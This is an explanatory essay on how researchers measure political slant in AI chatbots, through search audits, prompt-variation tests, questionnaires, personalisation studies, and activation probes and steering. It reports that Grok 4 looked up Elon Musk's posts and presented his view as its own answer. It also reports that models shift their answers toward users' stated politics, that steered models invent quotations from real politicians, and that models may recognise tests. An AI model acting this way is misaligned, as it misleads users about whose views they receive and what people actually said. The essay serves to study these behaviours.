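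Another company, Forum AI, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or the choice of sources. Because that figure combines three different faults, it is weak evidence of slant. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while those from Grok mostly leaned right. In 35% of answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT. Material from state media can therefore enter an answer through search as well as training, although with search the reader at least has a link.

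### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving an opinion. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) reports reproducing this on the first attempt. Willison asked "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and allowed only a one-word answer. In its displayed reasoning, the model wrote that it had no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and the social network X for his posts on the subject. The searches returned ten web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

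One user reported a run in which Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok exceeded the word limit with a long comparison of the arguments on both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok also tended to look up Musk's posts when users asked about abortion or US immigration.

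The system prompt did not explain the searches. It never mentioned Musk's views, and its instruction for controversial questions was to look for sources that represented all sides. Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". The company added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also quotes a second new instruction not to search when a question concerned the model's own identity, behaviour or preferences.

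### Using a source or having a stance

The opinion in Grok's answer came from Musk's posts, and if Musk had posted the opposite, Grok might have given the opposite answer. But no user had supplied the posts. Grok selected them because of information about its owner in the model and its system prompt.

By the working definition, a stance on Israel would have to persist when the supplied text stays the same, and Willison's evidence does not show that. One could test it by giving Grok two invented sets of posts under Musk's name, one supporting each side. If its answer followed the posts, Grok would have a habit of deferring to Musk and no settled view of the conflict, but its users would still be getting Musk's opinion.

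The one-word answer also did not show that the view was borrowed. "Musk supports Israel" would have attributed the view to Musk, but "Israel" presented it as the model's own. Only users who opened the reasoning could see where the model had looked.

A model's habits in choosing sources can still amount to a political stance. Suppose a chatbot gets the same question about senators from both parties, but searches for scandals involving one party's senators and achievements by the other's. Even if it summarizes the pages faithfully, the difference can't be blamed on the sources, because the model chose them. Investigators studying a chatbot that searches should therefore look for a stance in what it chooses to read as well as in what it writes.

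xAI's remedy may make the origin of an opinion harder to find. An answer from "independent analysis" still depends on background knowledge and post-training. If training had already given Grok views like Musk's, its answers could stay the same while the searches that revealed a possible source disappeared.

### What a citation shows

A citation shows the reader where to look for support. In the terms of Worledge and colleagues, it is corroborative but not necessarily contributive, meaning that the cited source may not be what led the model to make the claim. If a chatbot writes that Reyes "has neglected his duties" and links to a report on the missed votes, it may have learned in training to describe absent senators this way, and then linked to the page that fitted best.

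A page can also influence an answer without being cited. The model might read a hostile column about Reyes, then report the facts the column emphasised and cite a news agency for each. The agency's reports would support every sentence, but the column would have determined which facts the reader saw.

The placement of links is also a poor guide to influence. In 7.7% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit, a partisan site was the only source cited in the text, while other sources appeared in a list at the end. A reader cannot tell whether the listed pages shaped the answer or the model barely used them. With saved copies of all the pages, an investigator could delete passages at random, as *ContextCite* does, and see which ones affected the answer.

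Readers can use citations to check facts and may learn who publishes a site by following them, but citations don't show whether the slant came from the page.

### Separating the search from the writing

To find out, an investigator can run the same request in three ways. In the first, search is off and the model answers from background knowledge. In the second, the model receives a fixed set of pages with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable ones. In the third, the model searches freely, and the investigator saves its queries and every page it opens. These are invented average favourability scores for two chatbots' descriptions of Reyes:

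| | Search off | Fixed balanced set | Model's own pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Chatbot B | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Users would find the two chatbots about equally harsh, but for different reasons. Chatbot A is neutral until it searches, so its slant comes from the pages it finds. Chatbot B scores 0.3 lower than A when both are given identical pages, so the pages cannot explain that gap. Its own search adds no further slant.

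Chatbot A's result does not prove that the model searches unfairly, because most coverage of Reyes may be critical. The investigator can give A's saved pages to B. If B's score falls well below −0.3, the pages are harsher than the balanced set. The investigator can then run a neutral query, such as the senator's name alone, through A's retriever to see whether the model's wording or the available coverage is responsible. If the neutral query returns equally harsh pages, the model's wording is not the cause.

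Comparing the chatbots works even if the balanced set is unfair to Reyes, because both receive the same pages. This matters for a convicted senator like Renwick, because equal numbers of friendly and hostile pages would give too favorable a picture.

The run without search is the hardest to interpret because the model may refuse, hedge or rely on old information, and any of these can change the score for reasons unrelated to slant. It helps to choose events that happened before the model's training ended.

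The same three runs can test a single claim. If "has neglected his duties" appears about equally often in all of them, the model can produce it without the cited page. If it appears only when the model chooses its own pages, something in those pages probably prompted it. For Grok, the investigator would count how often it answers "Israel" with search off, with a balanced set of sources that leaves out Musk's posts, and with its own searches. Similar shares in all three would mean that Grok gives that answer about as often without looking up Musk's opinion.

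## Whether the slant persists across wording, task, language and reader

A chatbot that describes Senator Reyes harshly in one test may describe him warmly when the user rephrases the question, writes in Spanish or mentions having voted for him. Under the working definition, a stance must persist through ordinary changes in the instructions *p* and in what the prompt reveals about the reader *u*. An investigator can test this by changing the prompt without adding information about the politician, then comparing the favourability scores.

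### Changes that should make no difference

| Change | Example | Result if the model has a stance |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Describe Marlow" becomes "Tell me about Marlow" | Same score |
| Negation | "Marlow is honest" becomes "Marlow is not honest" | Agreement becomes disagreement |
| Answer order | "Agree" moves from first place to last | Same answer |
| Repeated sampling | The same request 30 times | Scores close together |
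| Answer format | A free description replaces a forced choice | Same side |
| Language | Spanish replaces English | Same score |
| Reader | The user mentions volunteering for Marlow's challenger | Same score |

Testing both a statement and its negation reveals models that tend to agree with whatever they read. Such a model would agree that a politician named Marlow is honest and also that she is not. An investigator who tried only the first statement would mistake that agreement for a favourable view of her. Changing the order of the answers similarly reveals models that favour the first option in a list.

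Some of these changes are at least partly relevant. A farmer may reasonably want to hear more about Marlow's work on farm policy than other readers do. But that work is the most flattering part of her record, so a description that suits the farmer will score as more favorable even if the model has no tendency to please readers. Investigators can reduce this problem by asking about the same part of the record each time.

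### Separating the name, the wording and chance

Suppose that two models each summarise one article many times. The investigator puts either Marlow's or Reyes's name in the article and words the request in three ways. These are invented average favourability scores:

| | "Describe the senator" | "Tell me about the senator" | "What is the senator like?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, Marlow | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
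| Model A, Reyes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Model B, Marlow | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Model B, Reyes | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The score of any one summary is a sum of five parts:

*v* = μ + *a* + *b* + *c* + ε

Here μ is the model's overall average, *a* is the effect of the senator's name and *b* is the effect of the wording. The interaction *c* is what a particular pairing of name and wording adds, and ε is the chance variation between runs. If every name appears equally often with every wording, the variances also add up:

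Var(*v*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) + Var(*c*) + Var(ε)

For Model A, one senator's average is 0.2 above zero and the other's is 0.2 below, so Var(*a*) is 0.2², or 0.04. The other parts follow the same way, assuming individual summaries have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their average.

| Part of the variance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.040 (46%) | 0 |
| Wording | 0.007 (8%) | 0 |
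| Name and wording together | 0 | 0.060 (60%) |
| Chance | 0.040 (46%) | 0.040 (40%) |

Model A's output favors Reyes by 0.4 in every wording. Model B's output favors neither politician on average, but it favors Reyes by 0.6 in the first wording and Marlow by 0.6 in the third. Someone who tested only the first wording would conclude that Model B was more biased than Model A.

Running each request 100 times almost removes the effect of chance, but it does nothing about the effect of wording, which requires more wordings.

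*Navigating the digital spectrum* splits the variance of questionnaire scores in a similar way. The researchers tested eight open models on up to 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format, answer order and other features at a time. When they made the models' choice of words less random, repeated answers became more alike, but small changes to the prompt mattered more. A model can therefore give the same answer thirty times and still change it when the question changes slightly.

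### Questionnaire answers in 2024

Much of the early evidence that models lean left came from the Political Compass Test, in which people agree or disagree with 62 propositions, with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had used prompts meant to make the models pick an option. When they tested ten models without that pressure, five never or almost never picked one, and no model did so more than 75.8% of the time. In most of the other answers, the models wrote that they could not hold opinions, often while presenting arguments for both sides.

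Small changes of wording also moved the scores. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions. Its overall position moved further between two wordings than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Even so, the direction of the lean was more stable than its size, as both models in the experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

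In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues tested language models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They counted a model's answer only if it stayed the same when the statement was paraphrased or the answer options were swapped, reversed when the statement was negated or replaced with its opposite, and had a clear majority in 30 samples. Llama 2 70B, the largest open model they tested, was about as consistent across paraphrases as six human volunteers (a kappa of 0.89, against 0.90 for the volunteers), but much worse at reversing its answer to a negated statement. Kappa becomes more negative as more answers reverse, and it was −0.69 for the volunteers but only −0.36 for the model.

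On the statements that passed every test, the models' answers still agreed more with left-leaning parties. But the larger models' answers favored law-and-order policies as well as environmental protection and welfare, and showed no clear position on migration. Ceron and colleagues therefore concluded that the models had political biases on particular policies but no consistent worldview.

These models are now old, and in that study larger models were more reliable. But the questionnaires cause some of the problems. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculates that a model that always picked the first option on the Political Compass Test would score 4.36 out of 10 towards authoritarianism, whatever the propositions were. A model that answered at random would score in the centre and look moderate. The smallest model in the study did score there, and only half of its answers were left-libertarian,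 as expected by chance, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma model.

More recent work also finds that wording affects results. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that the prompt significantly changed scores on a second political quiz, while none of the settings that control random word choice did. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), a one-line clarification of the answer scale changed the direction and size of the political division in the models' choices.

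### A questionnaire and 48 referendums in Switzerland

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested whether a model's lean on a questionnaire carries over to decisions about actual laws. In the first part, 66 models answered a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. In the second, nine leading models voted yes or no on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, after reading the government's summary of each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these votes in German, so the main comparison covers the other eight models.

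On the questionnaire, the models were centre-left. They generally agreed less with parties further to the right, with an average rank correlation of −0.77. On the referendums, the average correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with centrist parties. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position on the referendums.

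Barmettler suggests that a model may support a progressive principle but reject a specific bill that has costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will look less left-wing. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. Mistral Large behaved similarly. A general reluctance to approve change explains these votes better than a preference for either side.

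But the other six models did not vote no significantly more often than yes, so this reluctance cannot explain the whole shift. The two tests also covered different proposals and used different answer scales. Some models may have remembered the results, since GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98% of the time. If centrist parties usually won, remembering the results would make a model look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on referendums held after a model's release, but even the models with enough of these votes to test had very few.

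Language affected some models much more than others. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94% and Mistral on 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh requests. The language effects that Buyl and colleagues found in descriptions of politicians may therefore vary greatly between models.

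### 77 writing tasks on Swedish issues

People often ask chatbots to write something, but rarely to fill in a questionnaire. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied writing requests before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media captions, and wrote neutral, supportive and opposing versions of each request. Six models produced 148,302 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each usable response as a refusal or placed it on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it.

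For the neutral requests, the researchers counted a clear tendency when at least half of a model's texts on an issue had the same label. GPT showed a clear tendency on 84 of the 107 issues, and on 77 of those it mostly wrote balanced texts. Grok 4.3 showed one on 59 issues, and on 50 of those most of its texts gave only arguments in favour. No model mainly opposed any proposal. The wording of the requests may have contributed to this, because the study's example of a neutral request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites agreement.

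Grok differed most from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), it averaged 1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. Two proposals about gender lean in opposite political directions. Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender (the others averaged 0.83) and 1.92 on repealing the law on gender recognition (the others averaged 0.79). It was more conservative than the others on both, supporting the first proposal less and the second more, so a tendency to agree could not explain both differences.

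Yet even Grok's position varied with the writing task. When asked for 77 texts on a third legal gender, it wrote 12 in favour, 37 against and 25 that were balanced, and it refused three times. When the request took a side, all six models usually followed it. They wrote in favour for 83% to 93% of favourable requests and against for 97% to 99% of unfavourable ones.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that, among Sweden's parties, the Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, with the centre-right Moderates practically tied with them for Grok, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The comparison is also not very informative about models that usually write balanced text. A model that scored 0 on every issue would be closest to whichever party most often chose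 the milder answers (−1 or 1 instead of −2 or 2), regardless of that party's politics.

The Swedish results are better evidence about differences between models, because every model had the same tasks and judge. The researchers have not finished checking the judge's labels against human ones. They also sent each request only once, so they cannot tell how much of the variation between tasks is due to chance.

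### Readers who state their politics

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,700 invented user profiles, followed by survey questions on topics such as immigration and climate policy. The profiles varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. All eight models with enough usable answers shifted their answers towards the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The other characteristics had only small effects.

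Users also reveal their politics through their choice of words. In another part of the study, the researchers replaced politically loaded terms, for example "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". This reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. The policy in question stayed the same, but the terms differ in meaning as well as in political association, so replacing them changes more than a paraphrase would.

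A model can adapt to its readers and still have a lean of its own. Suppose a model's descriptions of Reyes score 0.2 when it has no information about the user, and shift by 0.3 towards the user's view when it does. His supporters would get descriptions that score 0.5 and his opponents would get −0.1. To detect both the lean and the adaptation, a study would need to measure the average score, which is still 0.2 if the two groups are the same size, as well as the 0.6 gap between them.

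*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence that a model's political slant is separate from how much it adjusts to the user. Assigning a model a political persona changed its answers considerably, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far those answers then shifted in response to the user.

In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with different politics and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines. The chatbots adapted to each user's ideology over the conversation, even though the users didn't name it.

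Most of this work concerns political issues, but *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, an early study of ChatGPT-3.5, covers public figures. The model tended to give more positive statements about left-leaning politicians to users who said they were left-leaning.

### ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 midterms

An invented profile at the top of a prompt is much more conspicuous than the information a chatbot has stored about a real user. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton therefore recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension sent questions about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news through the participants' own accounts.

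Each participant's account answered every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two answers to the same question usually differ a little even when nothing has changed, and the repeats measure that difference. If *G*₁ is the average gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without, and *G*₀ is the average gap between two answers in the same setting, then

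memory effect = *G*₁ − *G*₀

For example, if answers differed by 0.6 points between settings and by 0.5 points when the same question was repeated in one setting, only 0.1 would be due to memory. Without the repeats, an investigator might attribute the whole 0.6 to personalisation.

The actual effect, counting changes in either direction, was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side). On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, which is equivalent to moving fewer than one answer in ten by a full point.

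Individual answers sometimes changed much more. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote, the answer with memory off was rated 0. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, both with memory on.

The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. A user would have trouble noticing this kind of slant without seeing another user's answer, because each answer could be accurate, polite and well sourced.

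These results are preliminary and may understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users. Even with memory off, it often has access to a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison answers were not completely impersonal. The effect looks much smaller than the one Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found, but their models received an explicit political label and had to choose from five answers. Many people's saved conversations, by contrast, probably contain little about politics.

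Using participants' own accounts may also make an audit look more like ordinary use to the model. Models now often identify prompts as possible tests, and it is unclear how much this affects political tests. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, for example, report no check for this in their main text.

### Forced to name a candidate

ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate in the Princeton audit, but a prompt that demands a name can produce a recommendation every time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by the design studio Convovo covering nearly 500 midterm races. The prompt asked each model whom to vote for and told it to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%.

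OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The instruction not to hedge probably matters too, because a forced choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. A model with a very slight but consistent preference for one party can name that party's candidate 97% of the time, yet write nearly identical descriptions of both candidates when it doesn't have to choose between them.

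### No stance, or one that depends on context

A model's answers may be unstable because it has no stance to measure. GPT-3.5's answers about sex outside marriage fit this explanation, because they changed when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" instead of its "view", and there is little reason for the two to differ on this subject. A small model that scores as politically centrist because it answers at random also fits.

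Another explanation is that the model has stable tendencies that depend on context. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues argue for this view in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 43 models to vote on bills in Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer voter surveys. Models that looked moderate overall often gave strongly liberal responses on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others. When the researchers repeated a prompt exactly, the models nearly always gave the same answer. They conclude that a model has a set of response patterns that depend on its role and instructions, rather than a single underlying ideology.

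Repeating the test can help distinguish the two explanations. Model B preferred Reyes when asked to "describe the senator". If it prefers Reyes again in new runs, and also when asked to "give a description of the senator", its lean depends on the context in a regular way. If the preference disappears or reverses, the first result was probably an accident of wording.

By this standard, the shift towards a user's ideology is clearly regular, since every model with enough usable answers moved in the predicted direction. Grok's conservative difference on Swedish gender policy was also consistent, appearing on two opposite proposals. The contradictions in the 2024 questionnaires look much more like accidents. So neither explanation fits every model and issue.

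People are not fully consistent either. The six volunteers in Ceron and colleagues' study sometimes failed to reverse their answers when a statement was negated, and the framing of a question affects what people say about politics. If having political views required complete stability, most voters would not have any. But people usually have a reason to keep their answers consistent, such as party loyalty or a fear of looking foolish, and Aldahoul and colleagues point out that a model does not have these pressures.

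If a lean depends on the context, the claim about it should name the context. Röttger and colleagues recommend such "local rather than global claims". The Swiss results, for instance, support the claim that the models were centre-left on one questionnaire, but not that they would favour left-wing parties in a referendum. Similarly, an investigator might find that a model describes Marlow unfavourably in voter guides but not in biographies. This tendency is narrower than the working definition requires, but it still matters to anyone who reads the voter guide.

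### Consistent answers from a consistent source

A slant that persists across wording, task, language and reader may still come from a hostile article, one-sided training data or the politician's actual record, because these stay the same too.

According to Bot Mutiny, when Grok recommended how to vote, its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Grok preferred Republicans consistently across hundreds of races, but it also used these sources throughout, so the consistency doesn't show whether the preference came from the model or its sources. Giving Grok and GPT the same pages about each race would show whether the pages explain the difference between their recommendations.

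## Partisan representations inside the model

Giving two models the same pages can show that differences between the models affect their recommendations, but not which differences are responsible. If a model has open weights, researchers can download it and record the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. Several teams have found patterns in those numbers that correspond to political party. A model would need such patterns just to follow a political argument, so finding them does not show that the model takes a side.

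### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, and each of its lists contains 4,096 numbers, which mark a point in a space with that many dimensions.

A linear probe looks for a direction in that space along which some property changes. To find one for party, researchers record the activations for many texts by known Republicans and Democrats, then fit the formula

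Pr(Republican) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list with one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The product *w* · *h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If the total is high, the probe classifies the text as Republican. Training changes the probe but leaves the language model unchanged.

Steering uses the direction to change what the model writes. While the model is writing, researchers replace *h* with *h* + α*ŵ*, where *ŵ* is the direction scaled to length 1. Here a positive α pushes towards the Republican side and a negative α towards the Democratic side. Researchers can also remove the direction by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*. For example, with only two activations, if *h* = (3, 1) and *ŵ* = (0.6, 0.8), the score *h* · *ŵ* is 2.6. Setting α = 2 changes *h* to (4.2, 2.6), which scores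 4.6. Removing the direction from the original *h* instead gives (1.44, −1.08), which scores 0.

### Probes for lawmakers' ideology

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three open models with about 7 billion weights each. They used the 552 politicians with DW-NOMINATE scores for the US Congress of 2019 to 2021. These scores are based on voting records and run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They told each model to generate a statement by each politician and trained probes to predict the politician's score from its activations.

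Probes trained on half of the politicians ranked the other half well. The best probe in each model reached a correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. Because the models might have memorised the published scores, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes to 400 news outlets without retraining. The predictions correlated with human analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. While the models wrote about nine policy issues, adding the probes' direction to their activations made the text more liberal or conservative, most reliably in Llama 2.

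These probes learned to detect whose viewpoint the model was about to imitate. A model would need that information to write in Elizabeth Warren's style whether its own stance was for or against her. In one of the paper's examples, Mistral 7B wrote an essay that set out both sides of the immigration debate, and a probe scored its activations word by word. The scores were liberal while the essay listed the supporters' arguments and conservative while it listed the opponents', although the essay endorsed neither side.

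### A party direction in Llama 3.1

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. When asked directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe at every layer to identify the party. The probes did little better than chance in the earliest layers but separated the parties well from layer 14 onwards, with an AUC of 0.945 at layer 18.

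The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. A probe no better than chance would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Subtracting 64.4% from 94.5% would exaggerate the gap, because the AUC is not a percentage of correct answers. The average scores of the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly.

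That is still far better than the model's own answers, though the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on many thousands of labelled tweets while the model answered without any examples. Cross-validation gave a slightly lower AUC of 0.935, but Tam does not mention keeping each politician's tweets in the same fold. The probe may therefore have learned some politicians' favourite phrases as well as their party's. Even so, the activations clearly contain more information about party than the model's answers reveal.

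Tam steered the model at layer 18 because the direction was stable there and the change could still affect the remaining layers. Tam tested 150 prompts on contested issues, including the unfinished sentence "Bernie Sanders represents", and shifted the activations by 15% to 30% of their overall size.

| Change at layer 18 | How the model continued |
|---|---|
| Direction removed | Vermont in the Senate, followed by neutral facts about his career |
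| Pushed left | "the progressive wing of the Democratic Party", with Sanders as "a champion of the working class" |
| Pushed right | "the radical left", in text presented as a column by the conservative commentator Michael Barone |

All three continuations describe the same senator, and a fact-checker could find some support for each. Their favourability scores would differ widely.

The pushes also changed the model's answers to some prompts with no explicit political content. When asked which US locations were best to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a leftward push, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa after a rightward one. Neither push made much difference to its advice about cars or home energy.

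### Invented quotations from real people

The most important result for descriptions of politicians is that steering often made the model attribute opinions to real people whose politics matched its direction. Under the weakest rightward steering, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning about "a massive tax increase on hardworking Americans", which it attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. When steered left on a prompt about repealing Obamacare, it wrote a CNN interview in which the Democrat Harry Reid called repeal "reckless". Tam could not trace the invented statements to anything these people had said.

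An attributed claim may therefore be a product of the slant. Attributing a judgement to someone is fair only if that person made it. If a user supplies the three articles about Ellen Marlow, a checker can look in them for the challenger's accusation. But when the model writes "Marlow's challenger calls her evasive" without any supplied articles, it could be attributing its own unfavourable description to a plausible speaker.

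A scorer that counts attributed claims separately, or ignores them when judging the model's opinion, would miss this. When the model writes a description without documents, an investigator should check whether each quotation is real. Recording whom the model quotes about each party's senators also helps.

The model matched speakers to parties more closely than it matched them to opinions. After a leftward push on a prompt about adding seats to the Supreme Court, the model invented a statement by Barack Obama opposing the idea. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a follow-up, Tam acknowledges that the pushes sometimes moved the text in the wrong political direction.

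These examples also don't show that partisan steering causes the model to invent sources. With the partisan direction removed, the model still responded to the Supreme Court prompt with a false byline, including a date and time, for the legal commentator Jonathan Turley. The model may invent sources fairly often regardless of steering, in which case steering mainly affects whom it cites. Counting invented quotations in unsteered answers would show how often users encounter them.

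### Encoding a party without endorsing it

A probe that can identify Republican tweets from a model's activations shows that the model encodes party, meaning that its activations contain this information. The model can encode this information without endorsing a party, just as a historian can recognise a royalist pamphlet without being a royalist. Endorsing a party would require the model to evaluate that party's politicians more favourably.

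A model can use information about political parties for tasks unrelated to its own preferences. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, found components linked to particular parties in seven open models. They measured how strongly descriptions of voters activated these components and used the results to estimate voting in six national elections. These estimates were often closer to survey data than the models' own predictions were. For this method to work, a model such as Llama 3.1 would need to associate a voter's age, education and opinions with a party, whichever party the model itself favoured.

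Tam's follow-up provides more direct evidence that a score on the party direction is not a stance. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences and questions to the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of them scored on the Republican side, with an average of 0.169, but the model's answers were balanced. About two thirds of the average score came from a constant that reflects where congressional tweets in general fall on the scale. The largest other contribution Tam could identify came from a pattern linked to formal text with numbered points, which Republicans in the sample used more often.

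Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, came closer to testing endorsement. They built a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis, each by averaging the differences between the activations for pairs of opposite words. They then placed 9,493 common English words on both axes. If a model's activations linked one side of politics with goodness, words closer to that side should also have been closer to "good".

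With no system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B showed no link between where it placed words on a liberal-conservative scale and where it placed them on a good-bad scale (a correlation of 0.02). When the prompt told it to respond as a liberal Democrat, words on the liberal side also tended to fall on the good side (0.75). When the prompt told it to respond as a conservative Republican, the relationship reversed and was about as strong (0.79). The model already distinguished liberal words from conservative ones, and a one-sentence instruction was enough to add an evaluation to that distinction.

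A model can favor one side on particular issues even if common words show no general link between "liberal" and "good", so the correlation of 0.02 does not prove that the model is neutral. In the same study, the model's ordinary answers tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones on controversial subjects. When the model had no assigned role, a truth probe trained on uncontroversial facts also classified most of the liberal claims as true. The study did not test politicians' names.

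The truth readings changed with the role too. When the model played a conservative, the typical liberal claim fell below 50% on the same probes. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the large shifts occurred on contested claims, while readings for ordinary facts changed little. Their result therefore need not conflict with the experiment in which models playing Darwin and other historical figures kept largely the same internal representation of truth. For a contested description like "evasive", a probe reading may reflect the role the model is playing, so investigators should repeat the reading under several system prompts.

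### What the direction does in ordinary use

Steering can show that a direction is able to affect the text, but not that it does so without steering, because the push may take the activations far outside their normal range. In *The Neutral Mask*, the average Republican and Democratic tweets were 0.166 apart on the party scale. The largest push along the full direction moved the score by 12, about 70 times that gap.

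Most of that paper's steering used smaller pushes along narrower patterns, such as one that responded to attacks on Joe Biden. These changed the score by up to about 1.5, still roughly nine times the gap between the parties. The pushes made the base model write partisan text, such as calling federal diversity programmes "a joke" when continuing a sentence about them. The assistant version kept describing what the programmes were designed to do.

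Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but severed its connection to the output. A weakened connection would fit the evidence better, because pushing the same assistant model along the full direction did produce partisan text in the first paper. Either way, the party direction appears to have little influence on the assistant's ordinary answers to these prompts.

Removing the direction tests its role in ordinary use better than adding to it does. If the direction causes a slant, removing it should shrink the slant. The results in *The Amplifying Mirror* were uneven. Without the direction, the model gave a balanced answer on the minimum wage but wrote that repealing Obamacare would "lead to a public health crisis". Tam describes a remaining lean to the left and offers three possible explanations, which could all be partly true.

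One possibility is that training on left-leaning text, or on the preferences of left-leaning raters, spread the lean across all the model's weights, so no single direction contains it. Another is that several directions encode partisanship and the probe found only the main one. Researchers could test this by removing one direction after another until no new probe can identify the party. The remaining possibility is that the layers after layer 18 rebuild the partisan signal. Researchers could test this by probing those layers after the removal, or by removing the direction from all of them.

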